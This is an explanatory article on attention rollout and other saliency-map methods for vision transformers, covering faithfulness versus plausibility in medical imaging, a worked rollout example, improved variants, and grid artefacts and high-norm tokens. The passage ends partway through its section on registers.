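# Attention rollout and saliency-map faithfulness: what it means when a vision transformer's attention map falls outside the object it classifies

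## Vision transformers, saliency maps and the meaning of faithfulness

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and lets the patches exchange information through attention. The strength of each exchange is called an attention weight. Researchers often turn these weights into a heatmap and lay it over the picture to see which parts led to the classification. Attention rollout, a method from 2020, builds such a heatmap by multiplying the attention weights across all the model's layers. Heatmaps that score parts of an input by their supposed importance for a model's output are called saliency maps.

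Medical imaging is a major use of saliency maps, because a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a model will want to know what evidence the model used. Sometimes the heatmap covers the tumour. In other cases, much of its weight lies outside the structure that defines the class, on the background or at the edge of the image. The reader then has to decide whether the model used the wrong evidence or the map shows the model's evidence inaccurately.

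In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) trained six models to sort brain MRI scans into glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. The large vision transformer ViT-L/16 correctly classified 99.3% of the test scans from the Figshare collection. This accuracy is somewhat inflated, since nearly all of these scans came from patients who also appear in the training data. Experts had outlined the tumours in the Figshare scans, and for 40 of them Asare measured how the heatmap's weight was distributed. About 6% of the weight was inside the tumour, roughly three times the tumour's share of the image, and about 33% was in the image's outer border.

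If that border is a frame one tenth of the image's width on every side, it covers 36% of the image, and a uniform map would score about the same. But the border of a brain scan is mostly black. The study's two convolutional networks, an older kind of image model that starts by processing small groups of neighbouring pixels, had less than 4% of their maps' weight there.

Asare also tested the models on altered images. With everything outside the brain blacked out, the accuracy of ViT-L/16 on the whole test set fell only from 95.3% to 94.6%. With the brain blacked out instead, it fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. So the area outside the brain, which holds a third of the map's weight, cannot support the classification by itself. The test shows that the model depends on something in the brain, but it does not show that this is the tumour.

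These heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients rather than attention weights. Attention maps can behave the same way. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT to detect colon polyps with 99.7% accuracy. Medical experts drew boxes around the polyps in 50 images, and the brightest point of the attention map fell inside the box in only 36% of them. For a model with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy but different pretraining, the figure was 96%.

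### How a vision transformer classifies an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies a design from language processing to pictures with as few changes as possible. Medical studies often use the version called ViT-B/16, where B stands for "Base" and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers, called a token. The model then adds a position code to each token, because attention by itself takes no account of where a patch lies.

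An extra token, the class token, joins the 196 patch tokens at the start. It belongs to no patch, and its initial values are the same for every image. All 197 tokens pass through 12 layers, and then a small classifier labels the image using only the class token. Information from a patch can therefore affect the label only if it reaches the class token in those layers.

The exchange happens in the attention step of each layer, where 12 attention heads work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter lists of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then computes

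A = softmax(QKᵀ / √64),  output = AV

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all 197 tokens, one row per token. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key and gives a high score where the two match. Division by √64 keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Row 5 of A, for example, lists the proportions in which token 5 receives the values of all 197 tokens, itself included. If a head spread its attention evenly, every weight would be about 0.5%.

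The model combines the outputs of the 12 heads and adds the result to the token as it stood before the step:

new token = old token + attention output

This addition is a residual connection. It means that a token keeps its earlier content unless later additions cancel it, and that attention supplies only part of what the token holds afterwards. The layer ends with a small two-layer network that processes each token separately and has its own residual connection.

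Attention weights set how much each token's value vector contributes to the output, but a map of the weights leaves out the values themselves. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) shows how much this can matter in medical language models that also take images. The study compared paired scans of the liver, brain and breast, with and without contrast agent, and selected the pairs for which the model answered wrongly on the plain scan and correctly on the enhanced one. The attention maps of the two scans were nearly the same. Unlike a ViT with a class token, these models attend to the image while they write an answer, but their attention formula separates weights from values in the same way.

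A heatmap also reduces millions of attention weights to a few hundred cells. For a single image, ViT-B/16 has 144 heads with a 197 by 197 table of weights each, or about 5.6 million weights, while the heatmap has 196 cells. The simplest method uses only the last layer. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) provides code for it. The method takes the class token's row from a head, drops the class token's weight on itself, arranges the other 196 weights in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. This produces one map per head, and the 12 maps can differ. Attention rollout averages over the heads and includes the earlier layers.

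### The families of saliency method

Attention maps are one family among several, and the studies that test saliency maps usually compare them with some of the others:

- Gradient methods compute how strongly the score of a class would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
- Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score to weight the model's internal features, and adds these up into a coarse map.
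- Relevance propagation starts from the output score and shares it out backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels.
- Attention methods display the attention weights, either from one layer or, as in rollout, from all of them.
- Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the probability of the class drops.

Occlusion measures how the model's output changes when part of the image is covered. Attention methods use the attention weights from a single pass through the model, and relating those weights to the output requires a further assumption.

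The families also differ in whether the map depends on the class. A Grad-CAM map for glioma can differ from one for meningioma on the same scan. *Attention Guided CAM* (2024) points out that rollout is class-agnostic, meaning it gives the same map for every class. If a ViT gives glioma and meningioma similar scores, a rollout map cannot show which patches raised which score. A bright patch in the background might have raised the predicted class's score, lowered it, or had no effect on the choice between classes.

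### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge saliency maps by two standards, plausibility and faithfulness, and studies often conflate them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models whose terms have spread to imaging, calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines faithfulness more concretely for heatmaps, which should mark all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

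Either property can occur without the other. Poolpol and colleagues note that a map may cover a lesion because of the image's structure or how it was preprocessed, even though the model drew on other evidence. A faithful map may also look absurd if the model has learned something absurd. Faithfulness therefore does not require a good model. The breast MRI classifier in their study was right only 57% of the time, but a saliency map of it could still be faithful, because faithfulness depends on whether the map reflects how the model works rather than where the disease is.

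According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers commonly measure plausibility by how closely an explanation resembles people's annotations of the same input. An expert's outline of a tumour is such an annotation, so the figures of 6% for the brain scans and 36% for the polyps measure plausibility. They are evidence about faithfulness only if we already know that the model uses the tumour or the polyp, which is usually what the map was meant to establish.

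Published work on brain imaging often treats plausible maps as faithful without testing them. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (Mbonu, Belonwu and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.3% accuracy for a ViT-B/16 and shows rollout maps for sample scans. In tumour cases, the maps are bright on the tumour. In healthy brains, they are bright on deep structures on both sides, which the paper takes as a sign that the model checks the brain's symmetry. It concludes that the "clinical coherence" of the maps makes rollout a practical tool. But a reader could find a sensible explanation for many other patterns too, and the paper has no experiment that would have exposed a wrong map.

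Other studies build further conclusions on the same step. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* averages a ViT's attention over brain regions to infer which regions are most associated with each disorder, so its claim is about the disease as well as the model. *GeoSAE* (2026) applies rollout to the internal features of a brain MRI model and assigns them to places in an anatomical atlas. Two of the features that best predict the onset of Alzheimer's disease are assigned to areas in and around the hippocampus, which the disease damages early. The practice is older than vision transformers. *Comparison of Convolutional neural network training parameters for detecting Alzheimers disease* (2020) used relevance propagation and also pointed to the hippocampus as agreeing with the medical literature. Such agreement is some evidence that a map reflects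 the model, since an unrelated map would not be expected to highlight the hippocampus in particular. The evidence is weaker than it appears if researchers publish only the maps that make anatomical sense.

Mixing the two standards is risky because a map can be persuasive but wrong. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation may deceive users into believing that a model follows a rationale it does not. Faithfulness, however, is much harder to measure. Researchers cannot directly observe the model's decision process and compare a map with it, so they use indirect tests, such as deleting the bright patches and checking how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that these tests make different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness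 and can lead to different conclusions.

### Four readings of an off-object map

A map can be brightest outside the object for at least four reasons, and more than one can apply to the same map.

The model may have used a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data set but has nothing to do with the condition. Medical data sets contain many. In the data that Asare used, almost all the scans without a tumour came from a single source, so anything peculiar to that source helps to identify the class. Simple classifiers given only the background of the scans, as features from general-purpose image models, reached 84% to 89% accuracy. A shortcut was therefore available, although the trained ViT-L/16 could hardly classify the scans from the background alone. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) describes a more suspicious case. A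 three-dimensional ViT scored best of the five models compared, and its average Grad-CAM map had a strong hotspot at one side edge of the image across nearly every type of scan. The paper suggests that the model used a shortcut but adds that the maps cannot establish causality.

The evidence may also be legitimate but lie outside the outline. A growing tumour can push on the fluid-filled ventricles or shift the midline of the brain, and a radiologist would take both into account. In Alzheimer's disease, the ventricles expand as the tissue around them shrinks. *ADAPT* (2024), a transformer for diagnosing the disease, attends to the ventricles as well as the hippocampus and cortex, so an outline of the hippocampus would count part of that map as a miss. Useful context can also include a suppressor variable, an input that has no relation to the label but helps the model cancel noise in another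 input. For instance, a patch of empty background might indicate the overall brightness of a scan, which the model could use to correct the tumour's apparent brightness.

Another possible explanation for a map that falls outside the object is that information about the object has moved between tokens. A heatmap places each token's weight where its patch was in the picture, but after the start the token also holds information from other patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads draw on most of the image already in the lowest layers. By the last layer, a token from a black corner may carry information about a tumour in the middle, and the class token may collect it from there. The map would then correctly show which tokens the class token drew on, but mislead readers about which part of the picture the information came from. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in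 Vision Transformers* (2025) gives this mixing as a reason why attention weights do not reliably reflect individual tokens' contributions. In some trained models, a few background tokens take on unusually large values and draw much of the attention.

Finally, the method may misrepresent the model. Attention methods leave out the value vectors, and the attention weights in each row must add up to 1, so a map will have relatively bright places whether or not anything in the image is relevant. In *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024), an ordinary significance test found a ViT's attention regions significant even in brain scans without a tumour. A test that corrected for using the map to select the regions did not. Disagreement between methods also suggests that some maps misrepresent the model. For Asare's ViT-L/16, one method related to Grad-CAM put six times as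 much weight in the tumour as expected from its area, and another put 1.2 times as much. The methods measure somewhat different things, so neither figure is necessarily wrong, but they can hardly both be a good guide to how much the model relied on the tumour.

The four readings can be told apart because they lead to different expectations. If the model relies on a shortcut or on real context, changing the bright region of the picture should change the output. Scans from another hospital can help separate these two, because a shortcut tends to fail there and anatomy does not. If information has moved, changing the background pixels should have little effect, while blocking the background tokens in a late layer should have a large one. If the method misrepresents the model, both interventions may have little effect.

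By these standards, Asare's result with the blacked-out background is evidence against heavy use of the border. The small remaining loss of accuracy could come from context, a minor shortcut or the unnatural look of the edited scans. The experiment cannot show whether the map highlights the border because information moved between tokens or because the mapping method is misleading, since it altered only the pixels and not the tokens inside the model.

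## How attention rollout is calculated and what it leaves out

The last layer's attention weights show which tokens the class token drew on, but not which patches the information originally came from, because tokens exchange information in every layer. Attention rollout is meant to trace that information back to the patches. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed it for language models, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it for images in the same year.

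### The calculation

For ViT-B/16, the steps are:

1. Average the attention matrices of the 12 heads in each layer. This gives one 197 by 197 matrix A per layer.
2. Mix each matrix half and half with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere: Â = 0.5A + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the mixed matrices of all the layers, with the last layer on the left: R = Â₁₂ Â₁₁ … Â₁.
4. Take the class token's row of R and turn it into a heatmap in the same way as a row of last-layer attention.

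The identity matrix stands for the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema write the attention step as

new tokens = old tokens + A × old tokens = (I + A) × old tokens

and halve the sum so that each row adds up to 1 again. This formula already contains two simplifications. The model adds A times the value vectors, not A times the tokens themselves. And the equal mix assumes that the attention output always counts for as much as the token's earlier content.

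Rollout treats each entry of Â as the proportion of a token's content that comes from a given token in the layer below. A path from the class token down to a patch passes through one token per layer, and its weight is the product of the proportions along it. The multiplication in step 3 sums the weights of all such paths to give the patch's entry in R.

Each row of R also adds up to 1, so rollout divides a fixed total among the tokens. Studies often rescale the result for display. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), for example, sets the lowest patch weight to 0 and the highest to 1. After this rescaling, a map whose weights range from 0.50% to 0.52% has the same contrast as one in which a single patch holds half the total.

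### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on language. In their main experiment, a small transformer with six layers and a class token read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The model was right 96% of the time. After "the key to the cabinets", it should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets".

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" estimated how much each word mattered by replacing the words one at a time with a placeholder and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. It then compared this ranking of the words with the ranking by attention, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Over 2,000 sentences, the average correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's attention and 0.71 for rollout. With gradients as the measure of importance, the correlations were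 0.46 and 0.54.

Rollout was clearly better than last-layer attention here, but the first layer's attention alone reached 0.69 on the placeholder test. A second experiment used DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, to judge the sentiment of 100 texts. Rollout and last-layer attention both correlated only weakly with the gradients, at 0.13 and 0.09. Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how the language model BERT chose between "his" and "her" in two sentences, and rollout matched the model's choice in one.

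"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" concludes that rollout approximates each word's contribution better than raw attention does, but it urges caution because the method makes "many simplifying assumptions". Both models in the paper's correlation tests had six layers, half as many as ViT-B/16, and the effect of those assumptions can grow with depth.

### A worked example with three tokens

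Suppose that an image model has only three tokens: the class token, one patch showing the object and one patch of background. Every layer has the same attention weights:

| Attention from | to class | to object | to background |
|---|---|---|---|
| class | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| object | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| background | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Softmax never produces an exact zero, so the zeros stand for very small weights. Mixing the matrix half and half with the identity gives:

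| Mixed weight from | to class | to object | to background |
|---|---|---|---|
| class | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| object | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| background | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With two layers, there are two paths from the class token to the object. One stays on the class token in the first layer and moves to the object in the second, with weight 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The other moves to the object in the first layer and stays there, with weight 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The object's share is the sum, 0.13. Three paths lead to the background, with weights 0.18, 0.03 and 0.30, for a share of 0.51. The remaining 0.36 stays on the class token.

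For L layers, the object's share is 0.7^L − 0.6^L and the background's is 1 − 0.7^L:

| Layers | Class | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.130 | 0.510 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.071 | 0.882 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.986 |

The background gets three times as much weight as the object in the last layer's attention, and about 85 times as much in rollout over twelve layers.

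Now suppose that the background token's value vector is zero in every layer, so it passes nothing on. For simplicity, assume also that the other two tokens pass on their content unchanged, and ignore every part of the model except attention and the residual connections. After twelve layers, about 84% of the class token's content comes from the object, 16% from the class token's own starting content, and none from the background. The rollout map is unchanged, with 98.6% of the weight on the background, because rollout doesn't use value vectors.

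The background token still affects the model in this case, because it takes up attention that would otherwise go to other tokens. If all attention to it is blocked, softmax divides the weight among the remaining tokens, and the class token's weight on the object rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which could change the output. A bright background patch in a rollout map may therefore matter to the computation without containing evidence about the image's class.

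### What the calculation leaves out

Leaving out the value vectors has the most obvious consequences, because a token with a small attention weight can still contribute a lot if its value vector is long. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in the language model GPT-2, tokens that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors than others. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

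Conversely, a head's attention map can have one very bright spot even though the head adds almost nothing, much as in the worked example. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that when nearly all of a head's attention goes to one token, the head's output is close to that token's value vector times the attention weights, so the output is near zero if the value vector is. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

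Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward network at the end of each layer, which holds about two thirds of the layer's parameters in ViT-B/16. This network does not move information between tokens, but it can strengthen, weaken or rewrite what a token holds. If the first layer's network erased the object's information from the object token, rollout would still count the later paths through that token in full, even though they would carry none of that information. *Token Transformation Matters* (2024) accounts for these changes by measuring how a token's length and direction change from one layer to the next and combining the measurements with the attention weights.

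Attention weights are never negative, so rollout cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Suppose that in a single layer the object's value vector raises the tumour score by 3 per unit of attention, and the background's lowers it by 1. With weights of 0.2 and 0.6, the two contributions are +0.6 and −0.6, which cancel. The map shows only that the background received three times as much attention. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that contributions that should cancel can instead add up to a high rollout score.

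Rollout does not use the final classifier either, so it is class-agnostic. Replacing a tumour classifier with one that detects the type of scanner would not change the map, as long as the layers below stayed the same. In PyHealth, a software library for medical AI, the rollout function accepts a target class as an input but does not use it.

The fixed half-and-half mix is wrong for most layers, and no single ratio fits both the class token and the patch tokens. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) measured how much of each token's content comes through the residual connection and how much the layer adds. In the first half of the network, most of the class token's content came through the residual connection, while the layers added a large part of the patch tokens' content. In the higher layers, the pattern reversed.

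The ratio assumed for the residual connection makes a large difference to the map, even when the attention weights stay the same. If the worked example used 90% identity and 10% attention, the object's share after twelve layers would be 0.11 instead of 0.012, and the background's would be 0.52 instead of 0.986.

Averaging the heads removes the differences between them. Suppose one of twelve heads puts all its attention on the tumour and the others put all of theirs on the background. The average puts about 8% on the tumour, even if the later layers use only that head's output. Jo, Jang and Park (2025) argue in *GMAR* that treating the heads equally mixes significant patterns with less relevant ones, and that the error then spreads through the later multiplications.

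### Why the weight collects on a few tokens

The background's share grows in the worked example, and this is a general property of multiplying such matrices. One can picture rollout as a Markov chain in which a marker starts on the class token in the last layer and moves down through the model. In each layer, the marker has a 50% chance of staying where it is and otherwise moves to a token chosen at random according to the attention weights. A patch's value in the map is the probability that the marker ends there.

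In the example, a marker on the object has a 30% chance of moving to the background in every layer, and it never returns. In a real model it can return, but a token that attracts attention from most others in every layer will still accumulate weight across layers, even if the differences in any one layer are small. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) deliberately uses the same effect. It applies a single attention matrix repeatedly until the result stops changing, then uses the final weights to measure how much attention each token attracts overall.

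As the weight collects, the rollout depends less on which token it starts from. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) cites the classical result that products of matrices whose rows add up to 1 approach a matrix with identical rows at an exponential rate. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this convergence in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 1 if two rows have no overlap and 0 if all the rows are the same.

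The coefficient was 0.17 in models with 3 layers, 0.0008 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy hardly changed. In the 11-layer models, all tokens had practically the same rollout row. If a ViT behaved like this, the class token's map would be almost identical to the map for a corner patch, and would show little about what information the class token in particular had gathered. The worked example is less extreme, with a coefficient of 0.7^L, or 0.014 after twelve layers.

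Biccari and colleagues note that the coefficient is 0 when all rows are identical, whether they divide the weight evenly among the tokens or put it all on one. If no token attracts much more attention than the others, rollout produces a nearly flat map. In their trained models, the common row differed only modestly from an even distribution, though more than in models with random weights. They stress that neither the contraction nor an uneven common row is evidence that the highly ranked inputs matter for the prediction. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) also describes the rollout maps of ViT-B/16 as diffuse and nearly flat, with weight spread over background tokens.

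The first layers have a special role because rollout traces attention from the output back to the input and reaches them last. If every token in the first layer gives a certain patch 10% of its attention, that patch receives at least 5% of the final map regardless of the other eleven layers, compared with about 0.5% if 196 patches shared the map evenly. First-layer attention patterns can therefore strongly affect the map even when they have little to do with the classification.

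### Repaired versions

Some fixes keep the attention weights but change how they are combined across layers. One is attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced together with rollout. It treats the network as a system of pipes whose capacities are the mixed attention weights, and computes the largest possible flow between the class token and each input token. Only the narrowest pipe limits how much a path can carry, so long paths do not weaken as they do in rollout, which multiplies the weights.

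In the twelve-layer example, the maximum flow is 0.7 for the object and 1.0 for the background, so the object no longer disappears. The two numbers do not add up to 1 because the method computes each token's flow separately. But attention flow still gives the background the higher score, even when the background's value vector is zero. It is also far slower, because the number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Chefer and colleagues left it out of their experiments for this reason.

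Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, also blame the way rollout combines layers. They found that multiplying many small numbers can reduce the scores to almost nothing, and that the early layers add noise. In plain rollout, a single patch's score can vanish this way, although the scores always sum to 1. Their method, SkipPLUS, computes a separate map from each layer in the second half of the model to the end, then adds the maps together. It works with many ways of scoring tokens, including some that account for value vectors and other parts of each layer.

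Applying SkipPLUS to plain rollout in the worked example raises the object's share of the patch weight from 1.2% to 14%. The rest stays on the background, which gets more weight than the object in every layer. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a similar idea. It found that in a small ViT, attention in the last layers drifted to the background and the early layers were noisy, so it runs rollout over a selected range of layers that excludes the early ones.

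Skipping layers brings back the problem that rollout was designed to solve. A map that starts in the seventh layer scores the tokens after they have exchanged information through six layers, so a background token may already hold information about the object.

Chefer and colleagues changed what goes into the product. Their method chooses a class and computes two numbers for every attention weight. One is the gradient, which is how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in the weight. The other is a relevance score, which comes from sharing out the class score backwards through all the layers. They multiply the two, set negative results to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix:

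Ā = I + average over heads of (gradient × relevance)⁺

Chefer and colleagues then multiply these matrices across layers, as in rollout. The resulting map depends on the class, and heads with little effect on the class score receive little weight. The method also solves the problem of the empty background token. If a token's value vector is zero, a small change in the attention to it does not alter the output, so the gradient is zero and the token receives no weight. The method still does not show evidence against a class, because it discards the negative products. Most of the improvement came from the gradients and relevance scores rather than from combining the layers. When they used only the layer closest to the output, their test scores fell moderately.

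"Gradient rollout" refers loosely to related methods that put gradients into the rollout product. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) simplifies the earlier method by using attention weights in place of relevance scores. *Protego* (2025), which detects images altered to fool a ViT, gives a formula that keeps the relevance scores but does not remove negative products, so two negative entries in successive layers multiply to a positive one. Interpreting a "gradient rollout" map therefore requires knowing which formula produced it.

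GMAR, the method of Jo and colleagues, makes a smaller change. It weights each head by the total size of its gradients for the predicted class, then combines the weighted attention matrices across layers, with an adjustable strength for the residual connection. Heads that hardly affect the prediction count for less, and Jo and colleagues report somewhat better test scores than for plain rollout. But GMAR doesn't change the attention weights within each head, so if all heads had the weights of the worked example, it would still favour the background, even if its value vector were zero. GMAR also uses only the size of the gradients, so it does not separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

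AttnLRP replaces the rollout product with relevance propagation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions of relevance propagation for transformers did not pass relevance through the feed-forward networks. As Nishankar and colleagues describe it, AttnLRP first divides the relevance of an attention head's output equally between the attention weights and the value vectors. It then approximates softmax by a linear function, which lets it pass the weights' relevance back to the raw scores, and finally splits that relevance between the queries and keys.

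This backward pass can capture how a token reduces the attention other tokens receive. In the worked example, the empty background token gets no relevance through its value vector. Its raw score still affects how much attention is left for the object, though, and the softmax rule generally gives that score some relevance, often negative. Rollout cannot separate this effect from the transfer of information. But the equal division of relevance between weights and values is a convention, and a different division would produce a different map.

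### Models without a class token

Standard rollout ends by reading the class token's row, so it is undefined for models without a class token. Swin, a widely used vision transformer, has no class token and classifies the image from the average of its final patch tokens. Nishankar and colleagues compared seven vision transformers and could apply rollout to only one, ViT-B/16.

Biccari and colleagues, whose age-prediction models also average their tokens, dealt with the missing row by summing each column of the rollout matrix over all the rows. In Swin, multiplying the matrices is also difficult. Its attention works within small windows, so a layer has many small matrices instead of one that covers the whole image. Swin also merges neighbouring patches between stages, so the matrices of different stages have different sizes. An extended version of rollout could handle the windows and the merging,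 but it would need further assumptions about how information passes through them.

### The case for rollout

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, defend rollout as a "native readout", a method that reads directly from the parts of the model involved in the decision. The attention matrices determine which routes information can take from the patches to the class token. Rollout takes these matrices from the same pass that produced the classification, without using gradients or altering the image, whereas Grad-CAM reconstructs the importance of each region from gradients. Jia, Zhao and Li predict that an explanation method will tend to be more faithful the closer it is to how the model reaches its decision.

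Rollout uses the model's real attention matrices, but it averages them across heads and multiplies them across layers, which the model itself never does. The researchers also don't expect native methods such as rollout to beat every other method. In their own experiments on images of semiconductor wafers, a method that hides random parts of the image did better than rollout.

The defence is strongest against the claim that rollout maps are arbitrary, because a map that is bright in the background reflects strong paths in the attention matrices from the class token to those patches. These paths are not enough to explain a classification, since a path can have a large weight and carry nothing, as the worked example shows. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout only to describe how attention could spread information through a model, and do not treat its scores as causes of the prediction.

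## Checkerboard patterns and bright background patches in trained models

Outside the object, heatmaps from trained vision transformers often show either a grid that spans the whole image or a few very bright patches on an empty background. Many readers would call the grid a checkerboard, a term from convolutional networks for a pattern in gradients. No published study appears to show a checkerboard in rollout maps. Nishankar and colleagues found blocky patterns with several other methods but got a diffuse map from rollout on ViT-B/16. The grids documented in ViTs have several causes, only some of which can affect rollout.

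### Grids caused by low resolution

Rollout produces one score per patch, so every rollout map starts as a coarse grid. Mbonu and colleagues, for example, made their brain tumour maps by enlarging a 14 by 14 grid of scores to 224 by 224 pixels. They used bilinear interpolation, which blends the scores of neighbouring patches and hides the 16 by 16 pixel squares that plain enlargement would show. It also spreads a single bright patch into a soft spot up to 32 pixels wide, so some of the colour covers neighbours that scored low. Any detail finer than a patch comes from the enlargement, not the model.

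The grid is coarser still in hierarchical transformers, which merge neighbouring patches as the image passes through the layers. Nishankar and colleagues examined three of them, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, which all end with a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ calculate one score per cell and enlarge the result by a factor of 32. The maps had visible square blocks whose edges matched the cell boundaries. The blocks were at least as strong in PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, which lack Swin's shifting attention windows, so the windows are probably not the cause.

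Low resolution alone can put some of a map's weight outside an object. One cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 2% of the image, about as much as a typical tumour in Asare's scans. If a tumour fills exactly one cell and only that cell scores above zero, about 44% of the map's weight still lies outside the tumour after bilinear enlargement. Coarseness can also make a map look better than it is because, as Nishankar and colleagues note, the peak of a broad blob easily lands on a large object in the middle of the picture.

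### Grids in gradient maps

The original checkerboard arises in convolutional networks that shrink the image by moving a small filter two pixels at a time. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a uniform 16 by 16 pixel image and a 2 by 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. Because the filter moves in steps of two, its positions don't overlap, and each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 for one pixel in every 2 by 2 block and 1 for the other three, which gives it a regular pattern even though the image is uniform.

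The checkerboard pattern may partly reflect how the networks work. Herdt and colleagues replaced most of the shrinking steps in trained networks with smoother ones, which they trained to imitate the originals. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the saliency maps became less noisy. The smoother maps scored 2% better on the insertion test but 12% worse on the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks may really depend on some pixels more than on others.

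A ViT's first step has the same structure on a larger scale. It applies learned filters of 16 by 16 pixels in steps of 16, so a gradient map can change abruptly from one patch to the next. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, mapped which pixels of a training image affected the model's prediction for a test image. They compared ViT-B/16 with two convolutional networks, and the ViT's maps consistently had a visible patch structure. Nishankar and colleagues saw a finer texture aligned with the attention windows in gradient maps of Swin, but did not measure it. Plain rollout uses no gradients, so neither effect can explain a grid in a rollout map.

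### Patterns tied to position

The position codes that a ViT adds to its tokens can produce patterns inside the model. In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) found grid-like patterns in the feature maps of all the pretrained ViTs they tested, including DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. A feature map colours each patch according to the values in its output token, so it is not a saliency map.

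Yang and colleagues had several reasons to suspect the position codes. When they gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, the output showed much the same pattern as for a photograph. A version of DINOv2 trained without position codes did not have the pattern. In a video, it stayed in place while the scene changed. They therefore describe a ViT's output as a sum:

ViT(x) ≈ f(x) + g(position) + h(x, position)

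Here f depends only on the content of the image x, g only on position, and h on both. To separate the terms, Yang and colleagues ran the model on many crops of the same picture. The content moves with the crop, while the pattern stays at the same place in the patch grid. They also measured how strongly the features depended on patch coordinates. DINOv2's raw features scored 0.44, the position term 0.54 and the cleaned features 0.22.

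This evidence concerns features, not attention maps. But the model computes its queries and keys from the tokens, so a component that depends on position can also change the attention weights and therefore the rollout map. Shifting the image by several patches can test this, since a pattern caused by the position codes should stay where it was instead of moving with the picture. Averaging maps across many patients is a less informative test for brain scans, because researchers often align the scans to a standard template, which keeps the anatomy in place too.

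Removing all position information is not a good remedy. According to *ElasticDino* (2026), it severely reduces a model's ability to represent how objects and points in an image are related in space.

### High-norm tokens and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known explanation for isolated bright patches. The paper compares the last-layer attention maps of four families of ViT. DeiT-III was trained with class labels, OpenCLIP with captions, and DINO and its successor DINOv2 with images alone. All except DINO had a few patches with extreme attention weights, often on plain background.

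Darcet and colleagues found that the tokens for these patches had an unusually large norm (length as a vector). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100 at the output, but a small, separate group had much higher values. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 by hand, which classed 2.37% of the tokens as high-norm. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them.

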